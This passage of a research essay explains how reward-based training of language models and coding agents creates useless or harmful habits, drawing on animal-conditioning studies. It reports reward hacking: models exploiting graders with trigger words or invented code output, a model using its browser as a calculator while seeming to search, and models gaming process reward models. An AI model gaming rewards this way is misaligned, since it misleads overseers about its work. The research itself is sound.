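|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later copy | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later copy gained more from both sets. The number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward can't explain the difference, since it was the same for both copies. Contamination is also an unlikely explanation, because the problems were synthetic. Something about the later copy made it respond differently to the same updates, but Mao and colleagues don't claim to know exactly what.

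They also trained a slightly later copy on questions made of random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. No run scored above 23% when they removed it. The instruction alone was apparently enough to bring out relevant behavior, which the updates could then strengthen. This somewhat resembles Timberlake and Lucas's experiment, where moving the feeder to the floor influenced which of the pigeons' existing habits appeared.

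Clay and colleagues found that random rewards can improve a model within a narrow subject it already handles well, but on a broad mixture of questions they make its output more random and damage its abilities. Clay and colleagues suggest that common answers benefit because the model produces them more often, so they earn more rewards by chance. This can't be the full explanation, because common answers also receive more penalties by chance.

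### Chance or prior repertoire?

If chance alone had changed these models, we would expect repeated runs to move in different directions, which is roughly what Shao and colleagues saw without clipping. With clipping, the gains were consistent across runs, and the model's use of code rose from an already high level. It therefore seems more likely that a bias in the training method strengthened an existing habit than that chance effects accumulated, although the conflicting results from Chen and colleagues leave the role of clipping unsettled.

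Mao and colleagues' results show both influences. When they trained the later copy of OLMo 2 on its own answers with random rewards, four of eight runs rose from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%. The average gain across all eight was 26.8 points, so the other four must have gained little, if anything. Luck seems to have decided which runs improved, but the model could improve only at some stages of its development. Across twelve copies from that later phase of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10 points.

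What a model already does also limits what any reward, random or not, can strengthen, because behavior that practically never occurs is practically never rewarded. Clay and colleagues rewarded models only for producing one particular movie quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time made little progress for roughly 40 updates, then learned to produce it reliably. Another that started at about 0.5% never learned it. The bug-fixing agent is therefore much more likely to drift toward extra file reads or repeated tests, which it already does fairly often, than toward a new useless habit.

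## Incidental behavior that goes with success for a reason

If re-reading the settings file becomes more common in all ten copies of the bug-fixing agent, the cause is probably not chance. The grader might be rewarding re-reading by mistake. Training might be strengthening a useful behavior, such as reading new files, and re-reading along with it. Or re-reading might have helped early in training and persisted after it stopped helping. Coincidence plays little part in such habits, although people often call them superstitious. A developer who wants to remove one needs to know which explanation is right.

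### A grader that rewards the wrong thing

Random grading mistakes mostly slow learning. Egashira and colleagues also tested mistakes that follow a rule, which a model can learn to trigger. The problems were sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. One grader accepted every correct answer and any wrong answer with the word "Certainly" in its text. Another did the same for "python". The researchers trained two models with each grader for 500 updates, then scored them accurately on 500 new problems.

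| Grader used in training | Correct answers, Qwen3-1.7B | Correct answers, OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Accurate | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts wrong answers containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts wrong answers containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

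With the "Certainly" grader, the models learned to open their answers with the word and then mostly did the sum properly. Their scores plateaued because once all four attempts at a problem contained the word, all four earned the same reward, which left nothing to learn from. The Qwen model's plateau is less impressive than it looks, because making the untrained model choose its tokens less randomly alone raised its score to 53.3%.

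With the "python" grader, performance collapsed. The models wrote code and made up its output, rather than just adding the word to an otherwise normal answer. The same habit had helped the Qwen mathematics model that Shao and colleagues trained with random rewards, but here it produced wrong answers, which the grader rewarded anyway.

To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a pattern as the average advantage that attempts containing it would have had with an accurate grader:

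C(t) = (1/|S_t|)·Σ A*(y)

Here t is the pattern, S_t is the set of attempts that contain it, |S_t| is the size of that set, and A*(y) is the advantage attempt y would have had with an accurate grader. The sum runs over the attempts in S_t. Suppose two of four attempts at a problem are correct, so an accurate grader would give the correct ones an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If "Certainly" appears only in the two correct attempts, its conditional advantage is +1. If it appears in one correct and one wrong attempt, its conditional advantage is 0, and if it appears only in the two wrong attempts, its conditional advantage is −1.

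Conditional advantage measures correlation, not causation. When an attempt contains the phrase "to the result", the agent is probably adding the numbers one at a time, which is a good method, but the phrase itself doesn't make the sum more accurate.

The researchers then trained OLMo 3 7B 51 times, each time with a grader that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Each phrase appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. The paper describes four of the runs in detail:

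| Phrase | Frequency at the start | Conditional advantage | Correct at the end | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | To use the phrase while adding correctly |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | To use the phrase while adding correctly |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | To repeat its instructions instead of answering |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | To answer correctly without the phrase |

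Phrases with a positive conditional advantage generally led to a plateau, even if they were rare at first. Phrases with a negative one led to a collapse if they were common but did little harm if they were rare. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, so their starting frequencies probably explain why their results differed.

The earlier formula for the average push suggests why frequency matters so much. An attempt with the phrase always earns a reward, while an attempt without it earns one only if the answer is right, which at first happens about 16% of the time. The push toward the phrase is therefore about q(1 − q) × 0.84. That is positive for all four phrases, and twice as strong for one that starts at 12.8% as for one that starts at 5.9%. But the model is also learning to add, and once 90% of answers without the phrase are right, the last factor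 falls from 0.84 to 0.1, so using the phrase adds little to the expected reward. A harmful phrase that starts out common can become dominant before then, but a rare one may not, and it then becomes even rarer as the model stops writing the kind of poor answer it used to appear in. Egashira and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, and they did only one run per phrase.

Two of their other results fit this. When the grader accepted wrong "python" answers only half the time, the models stopped exploiting the word and were only slightly delayed in learning to add. A Qwen model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the faulty grader had no effect on it.

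The number of mistakes a grader makes at the start of training is a poor guide to how much it will harm the model. A grader that accepted near misses only when they were too high, or only when they were too low, made fewer mistakes on the untrained model's answers than the grader that accepted both, but training with it produced worse models.

An accurate grader can prevent most of the damage without removing the habit. Using one for one update in ten largely prevented the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it for one update in two. In most cases the models still learned the pattern that triggered the faulty grader, but combined it with correct work. An agent can therefore become good at its task and still keep a useless habit that a faulty grader taught it.

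These results don't look like drift, because the plateaus and the collapse appeared with all three sets of random draws and again in a model with 32 billion parameters.

### Mistakes in real graders

Egashira and colleagues planted mistakes that were easy to exploit. Ordinary test suites also accept wrong programs, but usually because they have too few tests to catch a particular bug. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on 250 short Python tasks under two conditions that differed only in the tests used for grading. One condition used the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other used about a hundred automatically generated tests per task. Each condition had five runs of 400 updates.

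In training, 2,821 programs earned reward by passing the short test suites but would have failed the longer ones. On inspection, about 48% of these were wrong, and the rest reflected problems with the tests. But the share of rewarded mistakes was as high in the first few updates as at the end, and it didn't grow when Zhang doubled the training. The untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. On new tasks, the models trained with the longer suites did only 0.2 percentage points better than those trained with the short ones.

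This is what the formula predicts if a wrong program and a correct one both pass. They earn the same reward, so on average training doesn't push the model from either one toward the other. The faulty tests preserved existing mistakes more than they encouraged new ones. Zhang's models were small and the tasks were short, so the result may not carry over to an agent that can look for weaknesses in its tests over hundreds of steps. Such agents are a concern because an audit Zhang cites found that 25% to 28.5% of the tasks it checked in two collections of software-repair problems accepted at least one wrong solution.

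OpenAI has described a behavior of this kind, "calculator hacking", in models it released. A model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, trace its first appearance to GPT-5.1, released in November 2025. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls it a form of *reward hacking*, which means earning reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

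Rewarding the model for using the browser, without checking what it used it for, would produce this behavior, because trivial arithmetic in the browser would earn the same reward as a real search. OpenAI's paper and announcement focus on how often the habit occurs and don't identify which reward was responsible.

The habit was also hard to eliminate. OpenAI was tracking it by the time of the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which lists it as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". Williams and colleagues still found 35.2 cases per 100,000 responses in GPT-5.4, up from 11.0 in GPT-5.2. They had predicted 1.7 and attribute most of the error to differences between their simulation and real use.

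### Strengthening that spreads

A behavior can also grow without any reward of its own. Suppose the program strengthens token a in context s. With a learning rate η and an advantage A, it changes the weights by η·A·∇log π(a | s). This also changes the probability of some other token b in another context s′, by approximately

change in log π(b | s′) = η·A·[∇log π(a | s) · ∇log π(b | s′)]

The dot between the two gradients means multiplying them weight by weight and adding the results. If the total is positive, reinforcing one token also makes the other more probable. This resembles response induction in rats, where rewarding presses on one lever also produced presses on neighboring levers.

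Suppose the bug-fixing agent benefits from reading a file for the first time, so that first reads get an average push of 0.02 per attempt, and a tenth of this carries over to re-reading. If the agent re-reads the settings file 30% of the time, the resulting push of 0.002 is about what re-reading would get if it raised the pass rate by one percentage point. By the earlier rule of thumb, the effect would begin to stand out from chance after about 10,000 attempts. The model could in principle learn to read new files without re-reading old ones, but the direct updates to re-reading average zero, so they don't offset the push carried over from first reads.

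The best-documented example in commercial models comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which reports that the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting that told the model to be playful, accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

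OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy style was higher for outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the words themselves raised the reward, since answers containing them may have been more playful in other ways. Scoring the same answers again with only the creatures removed would have settled the question.

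So the habit began with a grader that rewarded something its designers hadn't intended, then spread to other contexts. As creature words became more common in training samples with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. The grader's mistake can't explain the second increase, because OpenAI applied the reward only with the prompt.

The habit probably spread further through reused model outputs. Developers often train a new model on text from an earlier one, and OpenAI found many examples of goblins and gremlins in the training data for GPT-5.5. That model launched without the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had found the cause, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but only after GPT-5.5 was already in training, so it added an instruction against mentioning goblins to Codex, its coding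 agent.

The goblins are only indirect evidence about outcome-only training, because the original reward was for style, and a final test of whether a program works would not have favored them. The spread should still occur under outcome-only training, because it depends on shared weights and not on what the reward was for.

### Habits that outlive their use

Vestigial behavior is behavior that once helped earn reward, no longer does, and has not been trained away. The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that much of the reasoning models write before answering is vestigial. Its main evidence comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study in which Andy Arditi and others trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to approve or deny loans according to a hidden rule, such as approving all Canadian applicants. The model learned to follow the rule, often while writing about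 other things, like the applicant's income.

Arditi then tested whether the trained model still needed its reasoning, by forcing it to start with the recommendation.

| How the model answered | Agreement with the hidden rule |
|---|---|
| With reasoning first | 99.5% |
| Immediately, with the original instructions, which asked for reasoning | 73.6% |
| Immediately, with instructions that asked only for a recommendation | 81.3% |

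The essay concludes that the reasoning is vestigial because the model can do without it most of the time, and attributes the drop in accuracy without it to the unfamiliar format. The format clearly matters, since changing the instructions recovered almost eight points. But the drop is still large when measured against guessing, which would score 50% if approving and denying were right equally often. By that measure, the model without its reasoning kept only about half of its advantage over guessing with the original instructions, and about 63% with the new ones.

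The reasoning might also contain a hint that the model uses later. For instance, the model might describe Canadian applicants in slightly warmer language, then rely partly on that language when it answers. The essay allows for this but treats it as a variant of deciding without reasoning. Researchers could check by taking two applications that differ only in nationality and swapping the reasoning between them. If the recommendation changes with the reasoning, it still depends at least partly on the reasoning.

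The essay attributes vestigial reasoning to training strengthening text that correlates with reward, even if the text didn't cause the reward. Under the formula for the average push, correlation isn't enough to strengthen text. But this text probably did affect reward early in training. An argument that an applicant's finances are strong makes a recommendation to approve more likely, and so earns more reward if approval is the right answer. In Arditi's experiments, training tended to make the model mention the relevant attribute more often if using it had initially correlated with correct answers, and less often if using it had correlated with wrong ones.

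Suppose one line of reasoning initially raises the chance of a correct recommendation from 50% to 70%. If the model writes it half the time, training's average push toward it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05. Later, the model learns to recognize the applicant's nationality directly and is right 99% of the time with or without the reasoning. The push is now zero rather than negative, so the model keeps writing the reasoning about as often as it had come to by then.

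### How often reasoning stops mattering

A better-controlled experiment covers many more tasks. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on 40 puzzles and exercises, rewarding only the final answer. To measure how much the reasoning mattered, they cut it off after each token and computed how probable the model's eventual answer was at that point. They call the result the *causal importance of reasoning*:

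CIR = (1/T)·Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

T is the number of tokens in the reasoning, p_k is the probability of the answer after the first k tokens, and p_T is its probability after all of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are and is zero if they are equal. A model that gives its answer a probability of 95% before it starts reasoning and 96% at the end therefore has a CIR close to zero.

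Causal importance fell during training in 19 of the 40 tasks, and in 18 it ended below 0.1. Yu and colleagues also measured whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. On tasks where the reasoning scored low on both measures, models trained to answer immediately did as well as models trained to reason, or slightly better. On the other tasks, models trained to reason did better by about 18 percentage points.

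Only some of this useless reasoning is vestigial. On many tasks, the reasoning mattered little even before training, so it was not left over from an earlier use. The researchers had also instructed the models to reason before answering, which partly explains why they wrote it. The clearest candidates for vestigial reasoning are the tasks where causal importance started high and fell. On these tasks, the model apparently found a way to reach the answer without relying on what it wrote, but kept writing. When Yu and colleagues added a reward for causal importance, causal importance rose without a lasting loss of accuracy.

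### Nothing to pay for wasted effort

Vestigial reasoning can persist because outcome-only training does not penalize it. An animal that wastes a minute usually has to wait longer for its next meal, but a passing attempt gets the same reward whether it takes 40 steps or 60, unless it hits a limit on time, text or turns. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* suggests that such a limit explains why one OpenAI model dropped words like "the" from its reasoning but kept writing long passages that seemed to do nothing.

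The obvious objection, which a commenter raised under the essay, is that a penalty for length would remove most vestigial text. The essay's author agreed. If each step costs c and an extra step raises the chance of success by δ, the average push toward the step becomes

average push = q(1 − q)(δ − c)

A useless step has a δ of zero, so any penalty per step discourages it, but a small penalty works slowly. A penalty of 0.001 per step would take 0.06 off the reward for a 60-step attempt. By the earlier rule of thumb, its effect on a single useless choice would start to be distinguishable from chance after about a million attempts, or about 50,000 if one tendency governs 20 such choices in each attempt.

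The penalty has more influence when every attempt at a task passes, because the rewards then differ only with the length of the attempt. Dividing by the standard deviation makes those differences as large as the usual ones between passing and failing, so training can favor brevity as strongly as it favors correctness on other tasks. A large penalty also removes useful caution. At 0.01 per step, training would discourage a final test run that raises the success rate by half a percentage point.

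The author also warned that penalizing length could encourage a model to pack its reasoning into fewer tokens in a form people can't read. An agent trained with a length penalty is also no longer trained only on outcomes. The objection is right about the remedy, but it also supports the explanation that useless text survives because nothing in the final reward counts against it.

### Habits that work only on the usual path

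Penalizing wasted steps doesn't prevent every bad habit. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) trained agents in a small simulated maze with a green goal and a purple goal. A signal at the start indicated which goal would earn a reward of 1, and reaching the other goal brought a penalty of 1. Each step carried a penalty of 0.1, so the agents learned to take a short, direct route to each goal.

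The two routes went through different cells, so an agent could tell which goal was right from its location and no longer needed to remember the signal. This always worked on its usual routes. The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made agents slip from one route to the other. Agents trained without ice often went to the wrong goal after slipping, because their location no longer matched the signal. Suau and colleagues call the cause *policy confounding* because the agent's routine creates the misleading correlation.

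The penalty on steps probably helped to create this problem, because it pushed the agents toward fixed routes. A coding agent could acquire a similar habit. If its final test run nearly always passes during training, because it runs the tests only after confirming the fix, it might learn to submit after the run regardless of the result. This would earn full reward until a task where the final run failed. Counting wasted steps would not reveal the habit because, unlike re-reading a file, it looks efficient.

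### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers could find out why a habit grew by changing one thing at a time. To test whether the grader rewards the habit by mistake, they can remove only the habit from finished attempts and grade them again. If hidden tests determine the score, removing a repeated file read can't change it, because the tests check only the final code, so the grader can't be rewarding re-reading by mistake. A model that grades the whole transcript, however, might give a higher score to attempts with repeated reading because they look more careful.

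Researchers can test for spread by leaving the choice to re-read the file out of the updates. Whenever the agent could re-read it, the training program would exclude the tokens of the agent's next action, whether it re-read the file or carried on. The program has to exclude both because strengthening one choice weakens the other. If re-reading still becomes more common, the increase must come from updates to other behavior.

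To find out whether the habit has stopped helping, researchers need saved copies of the model from different stages of training. They could restart attempts partway through, as Jung and colleagues did, and compare each copy's true success rates with and without re-reading. For written reasoning, the cutting method of Yu and colleagues serves much the same purpose.

| Test | Grader's mistake | Spread from useful behavior | Outlived its use |
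|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the habit out and grade again | Score falls | Score stays the same | Score stays the same |
| Leave the choice out of the updates from the start | Growth mostly stops | Growth continues | Growth mostly stops |
| Block the habit in an early copy | True success doesn't fall | True success doesn't fall | True success falls |
| Block the habit in the final copy | True success doesn't fall | True success doesn't fall | True success doesn't fall |

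The tests can give a mixed result, because a habit can have more than one cause. In the Nerdy setting, mentions of goblins should fail the regrading test, but without the Nerdy prompt they should keep increasing even if the program ignores every choice to mention one. Repeating each test in several copies of the model would guard against mistaking drift for a real effect. If the habit is blocked, a model that has always re-read the file may do worse at first simply because the situation is unfamiliar. This may have happened when Arditi made the loan model answer immediately. A short period of further training without the habit would show whether the loss lasts.

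## Signals that come to act as rewards

In the bug-fixing example, the agent sees its own test pass well before the hidden tests decide its reward. Animals often respond to such an early sign of success as if it were a reward. A *conditioned reinforcer* is a signal that acts as a reward because it has predicted reward, and it can strengthen whatever behavior produces it. If a passing test became a conditioned reinforcer for a coding agent, training would strengthen needless test runs even if the grader were accurate and luck played no part. The most common training method has no mechanism for this, but some methods meant to improve on it do.

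### Clicks, colors and poker chips

A hungry rat finds food rewarding without training, but it has to learn to find a click rewarding. *Applied behavior analysis and the zoo* describes how Skinner paired a clicking sound with food and found that the click alone then reinforced lever pressing. Dog trainers use the same effect when they click at the moment the dog sits, and they can give the treat a few seconds later.

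*Sensitivity to food and cocaine cues are independent traits* reports the effect in more than 1,500 rats. After a lever had come to signal food, the rats could make it appear by poking their noses into a hole. The lever reinforced poking in every group of rats, but more strongly in *sign-trackers*, which tend to approach and handle a signal for food, than in *goal-trackers*, which go to the place where the food will arrive.

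In 1948 the psychologist Robert Grice showed how much such signals matter when reward comes late. His rats chose between a black alley and a white one, and only one color led to food. The colors switched sides unpredictably, and after choosing, the rats waited in compartments that looked the same for both alleys. A half-second delay slowed learning noticeably. With a ten-second delay, most rats hadn't learned after more than a thousand trials. Grice then fed some rats in a box the same color as the correct alley. That color predicted food, so the rats saw a signal for food as soon as they chose correctly, and they learned much faster despite a five-second delay. Rats also learned faster if the two alleys forced them to move in different ways, perhaps because the feel of the movement lasted into the wait.

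Grice concluded that delayed food works mainly through immediate signals like these. The rats and pigeons that learned with 30-second unsignaled delays suggest that this conclusion is too strong. But Grice's task removed more of the incidental cues, because walking into a black alley feels much like walking into a white one, while pressing a lever feels different from not pressing it.

Poker chips can bridge much longer delays. In the 1930s John Wolfe, a researcher at Yale, taught six young chimpanzees to put chips into a machine that gave a grape for each one. Natural History's *Payday for Primates* (1947) reports that when the animals could earn chips by lifting a weighted handle, they worked as readily for chips as for grapes. They would not work for brass slugs, which fitted the machine but bought nothing. Moos, a six-year-old male, once earned 185 chips in ten minutes by lifting an 18-pound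 handle. Moos and a female, Bimba, worked for chips that they couldn't spend until the next day, but another chimpanzee, Velt, stopped working if he had to keep his chips for an hour.

The chips also became less rewarding as they accumulated. Moos usually lifted the handle at least 100 times in ten minutes when he started with no chips, but only 13 times when Wolfe gave him 30 chips first. *Token reinforcement and resistance to change* (Thrailkill, 2013) reports that in 1937 John Cowles confirmed that chimpanzees could learn to save tokens and to tell valuable ones from worthless ones.

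### How much a signal is worth

Edmund Fantino proposed in 1969 that the strength of a signal depends on how much closer to food the animal is when it appears. In the experiments he wanted to explain, a pigeon pecks at two white keys. Every so often a peck changes the color of the key, and food follows after a fixed wait. Let T be the average time to food from the start of a round, and let t_A and t_B be the waits after each key changes color. Fantino's *delay-reduction* formula is

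share of pecks on key A = (T − t_A) / [(T − t_A) + (T − t_B)]

Suppose food comes 10 seconds after key A changes color and 30 seconds after key B does, and the two changes are equally common. T is then the average wait for a color change plus 20 seconds.

| Average wait for a color | T | Delay reduction, A | Delay reduction, B | Predicted share of pecks on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 20 | 0 | 100% |
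| 30 seconds | 50 seconds | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| 300 seconds | 320 seconds | 310 | 290 | 52% |

The waits after the colors are the same in every row, but the predicted preference falls from total to almost none as the wait before them grows. After a five-minute wait, either color brings the bird much closer to food. After a ten-second wait, key B's color leaves the bird no closer to food than it was on average at the start, so it shouldn't reinforce pecking at all. By the same logic, a passing test would be a strong signal for an agent that had been stuck for 50 steps and a weak one for an agent that already knew its fix worked.

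The delay-reduction formula has no term for the number of signals when the rate of food doesn't change. In *Matching and Conditioned Reinforcement Rate* (Shahan, Podlesnik and Jimenez-Gomez, 2006), pigeons could peck either of two keys to turn on a light that appeared only while food was available. They divided their pecks according to how often each key produced the light, although the rate of food stayed the same.

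### Good news and bad news

In one procedure that Thrailkill describes, minutes when pecking a food key sometimes produces food alternate with minutes when it never does, and nothing signals which condition is in effect. Pecking another key turns on a colored light that shows the current condition. Pecking for that light is an *observing response*, which shows the animal whether food is available without making food more likely.

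In a 1972 experiment by James Dinsmoor and colleagues, pigeons kept pecking for a light that meant food but not for one that meant no food. This counts against the explanation that animals value information, which predicts that they should work for either light when periods with and without food are equally common, because the two lights are then equally informative. The conditioned-reinforcement account predicts the pigeons' preference, but *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* raises a difficulty for it. If a signal for food becomes rewarding by association, a signal for no food should become unpleasant in the same way, and might discourage the animal from looking. The usual reply, given in *To know or not to know?*, is that animals respond only weakly to the signal for no food or ignore it.

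Signals can even lead animals to choose an option that gives them less food. *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons* describes the standard procedure. If the pigeon pecks the left key, a red light comes on 20% of the time, and food always follows ten seconds later. The other 80% of the time, a blue light comes on and no food follows. If the pigeon pecks the right key, a green or yellow light comes on, and either one leads to food half the time. The right key therefore leads to food two and a half times as often. Yet pigeons and starlings prefer the left key, and rats sometimes do, as *Inhibition and paradoxical choice* notes.

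The preference reduces how much food the animals earn. In *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons*, the birds earned an average of 91.5 food rewards on their free choices over five sessions when the outcome of a risky option was unsignaled. With signals, they chose the risky option more often and earned only 51.2.

Conditioned reinforcement does not obviously explain losses this large because, as *Do goldfish like to be informed?* points out, the signal for food would have to reinforce choice considerably more than the food itself. Information might have some value of its own, or the signal might gain strength from contrast with a poor alternative, as delay-reduction theory would suggest. Each explanation has to account for the weak effect of bad news.

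### Reward or signpost?

Some psychologists doubt that these signals strengthen behavior at all. They think the animal learns from a signal where and when food is likely, and behaves accordingly. On this view, the click mainly prompts the rat to go to the food tray, rather than strengthening the lever press before it.

Even food can act as a signal. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* describes an experiment with pigeons in which food in one place meant that the next food would be somewhere else. The pigeons increasingly switched places after eating. If food simply strengthened the response before it, we would expect them to stay where they had just been fed.

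Another argument concerns how well behavior withstands disruption. Animals that have earned food at a higher rate in some situation usually keep responding longer when an experimenter disrupts them, for instance by feeding them before the session. If signals strengthen behavior as food does, more frequent signals should also make it more persistent. Thrailkill reviews experiments by Shahan and Podlesnik in which pigeons pecked faster for more frequent signals but were no more persistent when disrupted.

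Thrailkill then tested tokens with pigeons, which earned small boxes on a touchscreen at two rates and later pecked the boxes to get food. The token rate had small but consistent effects on persistence and inconsistent effects on pecking speed, nearly the opposite of the earlier results. Thrailkill calls this weak support for the strengthening view, but neither view seems to explain both sets of results.

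The best evidence that a signal can be a reward comes from testing whether an animal will do something new to get it. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, rats learned that cue A came before cue B, and only afterward that B came before food. They could then press one lever for A or another for a comparison cue with no link to food. They pressed both rarely, with no clear preference. When the levers produced B and its own comparison cue, the rats pressed more for B. So a cue can be linked to food through another cue without becoming something a rat will work for. The test also makes the signpost view less convincing for B, because the rats had never got food by pressing that lever. Both views probably describe something real, and the new-lever test separates them better than watching an animal respond to a familiar signal.

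### A running estimate of success

Some reinforcement-learning methods have a close counterpart to a conditioned reinforcer. A *value estimate*, V(s), is a prediction of the reward still to come from state s. A separate network called a *critic* usually computes it and learns from how attempts turn out. After each step, the program calculates the *temporal-difference error*:

δ = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)

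Here r is any reward received on that step, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor, usually 1 for language models. The error is positive when things turn out better than the critic predicted. If the agent reaches a promising state, it gets credit immediately, before the final reward.

Suppose the critic's initial estimate of the bug-fixing agent's chance of success is 40%, and the agent succeeds. The table lists the main events and also shows the credit each step would get under uniform credit, without dividing by the standard deviation.

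| Event | Estimate afterward | Temporal-difference error | Uniform credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the function | 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| Edits it | 0.7 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Runs a test, which passes | 0.9 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Runs the same test again | 0.9 | 0 | +0.6 |
| Submits and earns the reward | (attempt over) | +0.1 | +0.6 |

The errors add up to 0.6, the same amount that uniform credit gives to every step. The repeated test gets no credit in this attempt, so there is no undeserved credit for failures in other attempts to cancel. With an accurate critic, the probability of taking useless steps should therefore drift much less.

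The first test run gets +0.2 because the test passed, raising the estimated chance of success from 0.7 to 0.9. A failure would have lowered the estimate. If the test passes three times in four and a failure lowers the estimate to 0.1, the average change is 0.75 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0. An agent that would submit the same code whatever the result therefore gains nothing on average from running the test, even though a pass earns credit. If the agent instead repairs the code after a failure and then succeeds half the time, running the test raises the overall chance of success from 70% to 80%, and the average credit for choosing to run it is positive.

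On the left key, the chance of food rises by 0.8 when the red light appears and falls by 0.2 when the blue one does. Weighted by how often each light appears, the rise and the fall are both 0.16. The standard formula counts them equally, so a program using it values the left key at 0.2 and the right key at 0.5, and chooses the right one. To prefer the left key, as the pigeons do, it would need a learning rule that gives less weight to falls than to rises.

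GRPO has no critic to estimate value. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons for omitting a critic, which can make training unstable and takes a lot of memory if it is as large as the agent. Under GRPO, the credit for each step depends only on the final scores in the group, so a passing test halfway through an attempt adds nothing to the credit for the steps before it. Nothing in the algorithm itself can turn the display of a passing test into a reward.

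Methods with a critic don't necessarily assign credit better. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested an ordinary critic by restarting agents from the same point, trying several different actions, and letting the agent finish several times after each one. They then compared the critic's rankings of pairs of actions with the actual results. The rankings were less accurate further from the end of the task and approached chance for the earliest decisions. The critic could still partly predict how an attempt would end, but it couldn't identify the better of two actions early in a long task, when credit is most needed.

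An unreliable signal partway through a task can lead to worse results than no signal. In their experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded on 54.4% of simulated household tasks after training with PPO, the older method that uses a critic, and on 72.8% after training with GRPO. In a simulated online shop, its success rates were 51.5% with PPO and 56.8% with GRPO.

### Bonuses along the way

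Developers can also write the intermediate rewards themselves. A coding agent might get a small bonus for reproducing the crash, another for editing the right file and another for a passing test. These *process rewards* are like hand-built conditioned reinforcers. But Wolfe's chimpanzees ignored slugs they couldn't exchange for food, and they worked less when they already had plenty of chips. A fixed bonus keeps its full effect on training even if it is no longer related to success or the agent has already collected many of them.

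This makes it easy for an agent to collect bonuses without making progress. If each passing test run earns 0.05, the three needless runs in the example add 0.15 to the reward, and 20 such runs add as much as fixing the bug. Giving the bonus only when a failing test starts to pass isn't safe either, because the agent can break the code and fix it again. In an early case from 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a learning program for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

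Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a general remedy in 1999. The designer gives every state a *potential*, Φ(s), a score for how promising it is, and pays only for changes in that score:

bonus = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose there is no discounting, and Φ is 0.3 while the agent's visible tests pass and 0 while they fail. The agent gets a bonus of 0.3 when it makes the tests pass, nothing for running them again, and −0.3 if it then breaks the code. Any loop that returns to the same state adds up to zero, so the agent can't gain by repeating it. If the potential is also zero once the attempt is over, the bonuses across an attempt add up to −Φ(start) whatever the agent does. The behavior that earned the most reward without the bonuses therefore still earns the most with them. The proof guarantees this only for the best behavior, and doesn't rule out bad habits during training.

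This kind of bonus therefore has no effect in plain GRPO. All the attempts in a group start from the same state, so the bonus changes their totals by the same constant, and subtracting the group average removes it. The bonus can help only if the program credits steps separately. Even then, if the program counts all later rewards, the bonus only subtracts the current state's potential from the credit for the next action. The action can't influence that potential, so by the proof given earlier the average update stays the same, though it may become less noisy. To make credit arrive sooner, the program has to give extra weight to changes in potential soon after an action, and a badly chosen potential can then reinforce the wrong actions.

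A *process reward model* is trained to score each step, and its scores replace hand-written bonuses. It gives high scores to reasoning that resembles sound reasoning in its training data, so, like the bonuses, it responds to signs of success. Tan and colleagues note that such models need expensive human labels and often fail on unfamiliar material.

Optimizing against process reward models has gone badly in several experiments that Gupta and Joshi review. In one, researchers used GRPO to train a model to score well on a process reward model. Rephrasing the trained model's responses removed 43% of the gain in reward, which means that much of what it had learned was style. Another experiment used a process reward model's score as the reward for the whole response. For a period the score kept rising while the answers got worse, and a small model's accuracy on grade-school math problems eventually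 fell from 71% to 31%. In a third, a process reward model that wasn't updated during training became less accurate as the model it scored changed.

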